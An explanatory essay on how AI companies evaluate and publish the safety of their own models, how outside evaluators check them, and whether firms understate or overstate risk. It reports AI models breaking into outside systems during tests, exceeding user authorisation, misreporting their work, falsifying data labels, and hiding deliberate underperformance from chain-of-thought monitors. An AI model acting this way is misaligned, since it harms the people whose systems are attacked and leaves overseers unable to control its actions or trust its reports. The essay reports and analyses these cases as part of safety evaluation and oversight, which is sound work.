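# AI companies' self-published safety evaluations and who has authority over AI risk assessment

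## What AI companies publish about the safety of their models

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for abilities and tendencies that affect how much harm it could cause. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, run these tests on their own models before release. They publish much of what they find and use the results to decide which models to release to the public and with what restrictions. Outside organisations test some of the same models, mostly at the developer's invitation. The company that stands to earn money from a model is therefore usually also the main source of information about its dangers, and people disagree about how much others should rely on that information.

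### What the tests measure

In a capability test, evaluators push a model to find out what it can do. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI gave the model the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to find unknown flaws and exploit them. Security experts supervised but could not give hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the version of the browser it attacked turned out to lack some of the official release's protections. After another 12 hours, it had an attack that worked on the official release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

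A model that can break into a browser may never try to unless somebody asks. Researchers use propensity tests to measure how a model tends to behave. In one of the simplest, OpenAI asks a model a question that needs a web search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the final answer doesn't mention that the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, left this out ten times as often as Astra.

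Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks that a company uses to limit users' access to a model's dangerous capabilities. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's safeguards by sending it a mix of harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio marked for refusal (GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%) and let through 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Both rates matter because a model that refused every request would score perfectly on the first.

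These tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. A model that breaks into a browser during a test clearly has that ability, but a model that fails may have had too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI calls its own capability scores a lower bound. Some evaluators also assess the company's safety protocols, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. That is closer to an audit, a term that *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reserves for a formal process built on evaluations.

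### The documents

A safety framework is a company's own policy naming danger thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model shows a certain level of danger, the company must have a matching level of protection in place, and if it can't, it should stop development or release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. Frameworks lost marks largely because they used wording like "may consider" where a reader would want to know what the company will do. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less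 than it has written down.

A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. Cards vary a lot. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies mentioned tests whose results they would not share. Selective reporting means publishing some results, or some versions of a test, and leaving out others. Safetywashing, a harsher charge, means presenting work or results as a gain in safety when they show little or none.

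A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic publishes a system card with every release but expects to publish a risk report only every three to six months, so one report may have to cover several models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported results on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. It concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, so it wrote no new risk report. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Opus 4.8 thereby inherited the risk profile of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Two months later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic made a similar comparison with a model that it had already judged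 to pose very low alignment risk. Relying on an earlier assessment saves work and is reasonable if the newer model really is no more dangerous, but any flaw in the original argument also carries over to later assessments.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short descriptions of what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI began supporting outside tests of unreleased models with GPT-4, whose system card came out in 2023. After a government summit on AI in Seoul in 2024, the number of companies with a safety framework grew to twelve, and laws in California and the European Union now refer to such frameworks. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and scored from 0 to 2 how fully each one described the circumstances of the evaluation. Reports averaged 1.15 for explaining the test procedure,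 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for describing how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Risk reports are the newest type of safety document. Anthropic produced a pilot report on sabotage by its own models in 2025 and published another for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model links to the later report.

### From a test score to a release

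OpenAI's handling of biology in the Astra card illustrates the if-then rule. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at the "High" level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. This is hard to measure directly, so OpenAI tests for practical laboratory skill, which it guesses is one of the main obstacles for a novice.

One test has 322 questions from SecureBio about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks all the true ones and none of the false ones. SecureBio had given the test to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that up to 31%, took it as an estimate of the 80th percentile, and made it the threshold, which Astra exceeded with a score of 55.78%.

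This level has four tests. Because Astra refuses some of the questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge of making biological threats | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
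| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts the model as over the threshold on three of the four tests and treats it as High as a precaution. Without the adjustment for refusals, it would be over on two. The adjustment makes the assessment more cautious, but it shows how many choices go into turning scores into a classification. SecureBio wrote the virology questions and recruited the experts, while OpenAI chose the percentile, the adjustment, the other three tests and how to interpret a split result.

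The next level up is "Critical", where a model could help an expert make a dangerous new threat. The thresholds for this level are even less firm. For a test on predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, OpenAI set the threshold at 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing a threshold was difficult. Astra scored 0.42, and a version without refusal training scored 0.45.

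After judging a model's risk, the company decides whether to release it. OpenAI staff write an internal Safeguards Report, and the system card includes a public summary of it. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A company may still release a model that reaches a threshold. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model that the company released in two forms in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 with a different level of safeguards.

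A company's framework can also determine whether it tests a model at all. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* cites a rule in the company's policy that called for new tests if a model was notably more capable than the last one, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy did not require new tests, but Anthropic ran some automated ones anyway.

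### What outsiders checked in the Astra card

Outside biology, OpenAI makes four major claims about Astra: that its hacking ability is at the Critical level, that it is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol (more likely to stay within its permissions), that it is harder to monitor, and that it remains below High in AI self-improvement, the ability to do AI research. Outsiders tested some of these claims much more than others.

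The security company Irregular tested hacking ability with its own suite of 226 challenges, of which Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI defines its Critical rating in terms of hardened systems, and its evidence for that part of the rating comes from its own experiments, including the one with the browser. It has withheld the names of the products because they may still be open to attack. On this claim, at least, OpenAI rated its model as more dangerous than Irregular's results alone would justify.

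To test Astra's alignment, OpenAI used its own simulator to see how the model would have continued 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. OpenAI's automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced models, ran a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how much Astra's frequent suspicion that the setting was simulated had affected its actions.

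Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, had three days to test Astra. In one scenario, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not treat this result as much evidence either way. At one high reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples contained written reasoning about being in a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

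Models like Astra produce a chain of thought, a running text of their reasoning, which companies scan for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately bad answers, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concedes that it would probably miss covert underperformance of this kind, an admission that is easier to believe because it goes against the company's interest. The card shows no sign that Astra did this unprompted, but the finding casts doubt on every capability score, since a score means little if the model was holding back. The UK institute confirmed that Astra had far more control over its chain of thought, but made no claim about whether it could evade monitors in practice.

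OpenAI reports no outside test for the remaining area, self-improvement. One of the company's own tests used 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI says is below its threshold for High. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because they don't have those experiments.

### First, second and third parties

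A first-party evaluation is done by the developer, a second-party evaluation by a contractor of the developer, and a third-party evaluation by a body with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. An "outside evaluator" is any person or body outside the company that assesses its models or practices, whether or not it is fully independent.

Companies use "third party" more loosely. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the term covers outside labs that run their own tests, reviewers who check OpenAI's methods, and specialists who try the model on problems from their field. All of them sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. In the contract extracts OpenAI published, the tester is called "Supplier" and needs written approval before publishing anything. This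 goes beyond a redaction right, which lets a company remove material from an evaluator's published report. By the stricter definition, most of these assessors are second parties, even if their work is honest.

It can be hard to tell how independent an outside evaluator is from AI companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit known for measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans. NPR reports that it takes no payment from AI companies but gets computing power that it doesn't fully pay for. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab whose head of governance also chairs an association of evaluators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for the American government, as the UK AI Security Institute does for the British government. Neither has commercial ties, but both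 need a company's permission to test its unreleased models. The newest type of outside evaluator is the embedded evaluator, who works inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in September 2026.

### Two kinds of authority

Decision authority is the power to determine what happens, such as whether a model is released. OpenAI's leadership had this authority over Astra. Irregular, Apollo and the UK institute supplied evidence but had no vote. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

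An organization has epistemic authority when others accept its judgement without checking it themselves. A company can't give itself this authority, because it depends on what other people do. A journalist or official who repeats that Astra is below High in self-improvement, based on a test that only OpenAI can run, is granting OpenAI epistemic authority on that point. A company can have the authority to release a model without having epistemic authority, or the reverse. Every reader of the Astra card might agree with Apollo that its low numbers prove little, and the model would still be on sale. A government might take the release decision away from the company and still have only the company's figures to base it on.

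## The case for companies assessing their own models

A government may have to rely on a company's figures partly because few others can produce them, and companies and their safety researchers base their case for self-assessment on this. They say a developer knows things about its model that nobody else does, and has the staff and computing power to run tests that few others could. When it publishes the results, others can criticise or copy its methods, and rivals come under pressure to do as well or better.

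### Access and expertise

Outside testers often get access to a model late and briefly. Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra. The developer has the training data, the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the records of how its own staff use the model. Some of the danger also arises before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model with strong hacking skills could cause harm. Somebody could misuse it, or it could take actions that nobody authorised. The second can happen inside the company while the model is still being trained or tested. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One of the models involved was unreleased, so a check just before release would have come too late.

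OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company now monitors its models. Detectors read a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions and reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. An outside group would need access to the company's internal systems to do this work.

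Access doesn't guarantee that a company will look, though. Before that summer, OpenAI had not monitored all of its training and test runs that used tools, and according to Fortune (2026), the company learned of the Hugging Face attack a week after it happened.

OpenAI's best example of the argument from expertise is its test of gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. OpenAI tried to retrain the model to reach what it classes as High capability in biology or hacking, to see whether a malicious user could do the same. It asked outsiders to review the experiment rather than repeat it, saying that repeating it would take "infrastructure and technical expertise that is not commonly available outside of major AI labs". Over several weeks, the reviewers studied the method and the records and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and published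 its reasons for rejecting others.

That division of labour is sensible for a very expensive experiment. The argument is weaker for tests that outside organisations developed, such as SecureBio's virology questions or Irregular's hacking challenges. Companies can also ease the shortage of computing power, and OpenAI already gives some testers free use of its models.

The view that companies are better at this work once had some official support. In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, published its conclusions on how to hold AI developers accountable. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) calls internal evaluations "more mature and robust currently than independent evaluations", and so appropriate for many companies. The agency cited comments from the US Chamber of Commerce, three technology trade associations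 and the software company Workday, so the finding relied heavily on the industry's own account. The finding also covered AI systems in general, including ordinary business software, and is now more than two years old. Even then, the agency thought self-assessments "unlikely to be sufficient", partly because companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

### Publication and the race to the top

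When a company publishes its test results, other people can check them. OpenAI (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the Astra card, and on 22 September it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related evaluations, because it had configured the evaluations wrongly. Other evaluators can also borrow published methods, such as ways to update an ageing test. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra had already seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

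Publication can also put a company's own results in doubt. OpenAI's biology tests showed very little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, and OpenAI included that result in its system card, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Without it, readers would have had less reason to worry about the model.

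BSA, a software trade association, told NTIA that if the government forced firms to publish their internal assessments, the assessments would become less thorough and uncover fewer problems. The agency agreed that outside scrutiny might have this effect. If BSA is right, companies may assess their models most honestly when they don't have to publish the results. That would be a reason to let them test in private, but also to trust their published evaluations less.

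The last of the four arguments is that when one company publicly adopts a strict standard, its rivals' customers, staff and regulators start to ask why those rivals have nothing similar. Anthropic calls this competition a "race to the top". Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later. By December 2025, METR was updating a comparison of the elements common to the companies' policies. OpenAI also says it is working with industry partners on a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

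Companies have clearly copied each other's documents, but it is much harder to show that they compete to be safer. Governments pressed for frameworks at the Seoul summit, so some companies might have written one without Anthropic's example. Stelling and colleagues gave even the best of the twelve frameworks only about a third of the available marks. Meanwhile, companies still compete commercially. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it claimed to have beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A company that acted on its own test results to its own real disadvantage would be better evidence for the companies' case. OpenAI did this twice in August and September 2026, although in both cases it had other reasons to be careful.

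### The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow down until it had the right safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating, which it had never given a model before.

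OpenAI gave up time, computing power and some of its customers' convenience. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. It began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and on 18 August a significant number of its research workloads were still on hold because they did not meet the new security rules. It planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to defenders more widely. It warned everyone else that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

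Less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI decided that its safeguards were good enough, and on 3 September it released what it called its most capable broadly deployed model.

The attack on Hugging Face could also explain OpenAI's restraint. After the attack, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It would probably have had to do something like this whatever its tests of Astra had found, so these delays are poor evidence that a company's own evaluations restrain it. The extra monitoring and the limits on access are better evidence, since they followed from the company's finding about Astra. But that finding came only weeks after the attack, and OpenAI cites both as reasons for slowing down, so nobody outside the company can know whether it would have been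 as strict without the attack.

A Critical rating may also help sell the model. OpenAI advertised Astra as state of the art in cybersecurity, among other fields, and a security team looking for a powerful tool could easily take the rating as a recommendation. OpenAI also has a legal motive to disclose the risk, because a company that released such a model without a warning would be in a much worse position if somebody used it in an attack. These motives don't make the rating wrong, but they make it harder to infer how OpenAI would treat a finding with no commercial value.

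OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists seven things that readers most need to know about Astra, and the fifth is that it is harder to monitor. This finding does not help sell the model, and OpenAI could have left it deep in the system card. OpenAI still released Astra, arguing that it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short because it did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised or reliably tell them what it had done.

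*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. Customers would pay for persistence, so OpenAI was turning down something commercially valuable. But customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and gives a false account of its work, so a company that cared only about its product might also have held the model back.

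OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, and announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra. It also kept the underlying base model for later versions and planned to correct the deceptive behaviour with more training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. Even a short delay may have been expensive while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was about to go public, but there is no public estimate of the cost.

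OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-6.1 Astra than about the models it released. Jain told the Journal that it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not name them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out. This became a problem with the next model, GPT-6.2. In a passage of its card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. Without the shelved model's scores, nobody can tell whether the fault was much milder in GPT-6.2 or OpenAI had lowered its standards.

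OpenAI was also under a lot of pressure by the end of September. Its agents had broken into several outside systems that summer, and a few days earlier it had stopped much of the work on its most capable models after one of them got around its internet restrictions. Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to bar the company from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI would have struggled to defend releasing a model that it knew exceeded its permissions. This pressure helps explain why OpenAI acted on the problem, but the company's own testing found it before the model reached any customers. The episode is therefore good evidence that internal tests can catch a dangerous fault in time, but weaker evidence that a company would act on the result without outside pressure.

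### What outside evaluators accept

Outside evaluators largely accept that they need information held by the companies. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, it used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, and it tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this private evidence. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began, told NTIA that internal evaluation is necessary when a company can't easily or securely give outsiders enough access. In that case, it wanted the company to say publicly which dangerous abilities it tests for, how it tests for them, and what it would do if it found any.

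Companies know more about their models than anyone else, partly because they decide who else can examine them. Outsiders who are given access can also find problems. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Critics can welcome a disclosure without accepting the company's conclusion. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI rated a released model High in AI self-improvement for the first time. thezvi gave the company credit for admitting this but doubted that OpenAI's precautions would be enough when it mattered most.

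The companies don't claim that their own tests are sufficient. OpenAI says that outside assessments help protect it from "self-confirmation" and blind spots, and it wants more organisations to be qualified to carry them out. The case for self-assessment also doesn't depend on companies being impartial. Even if only the developer may be able to run a test, others can judge whether it was fair and what should follow from it. NTIA expected self-assessments to be the starting point for many independent evaluations. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss worked in much the same way, except that OpenAI chose the reviewers and decided which of their recommendations to adopt.

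## The case against relying on companies' own assessments

OpenAI used outside reviewers in its assessment of gpt-oss but kept control of it. Critics distrust that control for two opposing reasons that people often confuse. Some say that companies understate the risk from their models in order to release them, which would be a reason to discount their reassurances. Others say that companies overstate the risk, because frightening results advertise a model as powerful and help bring in rules that only large firms can afford to follow. That would be a reason to discount their warnings.

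### How a company can understate risk

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that AI developers can't credibly evaluate their own models, however good their methods are, for the same reason that companies don't audit their own accounts and drug makers don't approve their own drugs. Goldfarb and colleagues work at Forum AI, which builds evaluations, so they have an interest in the conclusion too.

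The comparison shows that a company has a motive to understate risk, and it also has the means, because it chooses the tests, the danger thresholds and the wording, and can change them. Anthropic provides examples of all three kinds of change, partly because it publishes more of them than most companies do.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the deadline in its policy. Some of the evaluations also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. The company judged the danger minimal, and its new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

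In February 2026, Anthropic made a more serious change by removing a threshold from its policy just as it was becoming hard to show that its models were below it. The threshold, called AI R&D-4, was the level at which a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model reached that level, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but added that the level was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy dropped the threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the only remaining threshold for automated research is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one.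 Anthropic did keep publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, so readers didn't lose all of the analysis.

thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, about Anthropic's wording. After Claude had hacked into outsiders' systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Calvin says Anthropic later walked back this explanation.

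None of this proves bad faith. A three-day delay is trivial, and a badly set threshold should be changed. The problem is that the company struggling to meet a standard also decided whether to keep it. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had also weakened commitments without clear justification. If a company doesn't log its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat from a commitment.

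### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's most disputed change was to the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, published in September 2023, set out "AI Safety Levels", each a set of safeguards for models of a certain capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that commitment.

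Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to maintain those against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors did. But it moved stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals on which the company grades itself.

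Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The second reason was that governments had been slow to act, and the third was that one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

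Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old policy would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. He thought this would badly hurt the company and do the public little good. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but his account is unusually good evidence for the understatement charge because he is an insider defending the company.

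Karnofsky concludes that a company will find it easier to be honest about risk if honesty doesn't oblige it to stop. A critic could agree that this obligation distorts the company's judgement, but argue for keeping it and having somebody else judge the risk. Anthropic has taken only a small step in that direction. Version 3.0 of its policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if Anthropic has heavily redacted the report and the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. In April, version 3.2 also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund say that for now Anthropic is "grading its own homework", although they came to see the new policy more favourably because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that a company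 won't keep.

People also disagree about whether Anthropic made a firm promise in the first place. A footnote in the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding, and another says that people made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replies that there is probably some truth in this, but that he has seen few specifics about who promised what. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. The critics have the stronger argument, because a company that benefits from being thought bound by a promise has some duty to correct people who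 believe it.

Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it dropped the pledge. The blog doesn't claim that the rise in value caused the decision, and the timing is weak evidence that it did. Anthropic's value had risen so much by 2026 that almost any decision that year would have come soon after a record valuation.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

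In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

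The finding comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Staff collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas, counting an A as 4 and a C as 2. The table compares the results with the scores in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

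| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | not graded |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded |

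The companies' own policies, where anyone can compare the old text with the new, are better evidence of a retreat than their scores. Six of the seven companies graded in both years scored higher in 2026, but compared with the winter 2025 edition, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell and only Meta rose. The indicators and the panel have also changed a little.

The reviewers also criticised the companies' choice of tests. No company had tested the flagship models in the index with a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something harmful. OpenAI told the institute that some outside testing had finished only after staff had begun using the model widely. One reviewer complained that companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and didn't explain how they chose which risks to test.

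According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might have given higher grades. Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the approach penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everybody is risky.

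Mistral's objection is reasonable for some of the indicators. One covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, and this is very hard to prevent once the weights are public. But Mistral also lost marks for having no safety framework, which a company can publish whether or not its weights are open. The objection also doesn't affect the finding about the four companies that weakened their pledges.

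The institute acknowledges that it could not verify what the companies said and had to assume that their official reports were truthful. Its index is therefore an independent judgement of evidence that comes largely from the companies. If they understate risk in their documents, the grades are probably too high.

### Safetywashing

A company can also mislead readers with accurate numbers. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything separate from a model's general ability. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on its results on knowledge and reasoning tests, then checked how closely those scores tracked the models' results on each safety benchmark.

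Scores on several benchmarks, including well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, closely tracked models' general ability. A company could raise its scores on these simply by building a more capable model, then present the improvement as progress on safety. Other benchmarks, such as those for social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), did not track general ability in the same way. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers who propose a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with general ability.

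The models in that study are now far out of date, and the leading companies' system cards put more weight on long tasks in which a model can use tools and misbehave. The relationship between capability and safety can also be negative, as with GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable than its predecessor but harder to monitor. But the accusation was still being made in 2026, when one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences were marginal for the largest risks. The institute still uses safety benchmarks for part of its grading but treats a good score as a minimum.

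### Why system cards might become more misleading

Some critics expect system cards to get worse as models become more dangerous. They argue that a company can honestly report low risk when a model poses little, but as the real risk rises, a company that still wants to call it low has to mislead its readers more.

Telling the truth also becomes riskier for a company, because governments become more worried and more willing to step in, and a company that slows down has more to lose if it believes the race is near its end. The company then has reasons to withhold information from its own government, which might regulate it; foreign governments, which might feel threatened; the public; and its own employees, who might object.

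Outsiders find it harder to catch a misleading claim. If development speeds up, they have less time to check a safety evaluation before the harm it should have warned about occurs. Companies also have more secrets to protect, so more of the argument depends on evidence that only they can see. A company can make a misleading claim without lying, because its staff may sincerely believe that their model is safe on the basis of weak evidence that nobody outside has tested.

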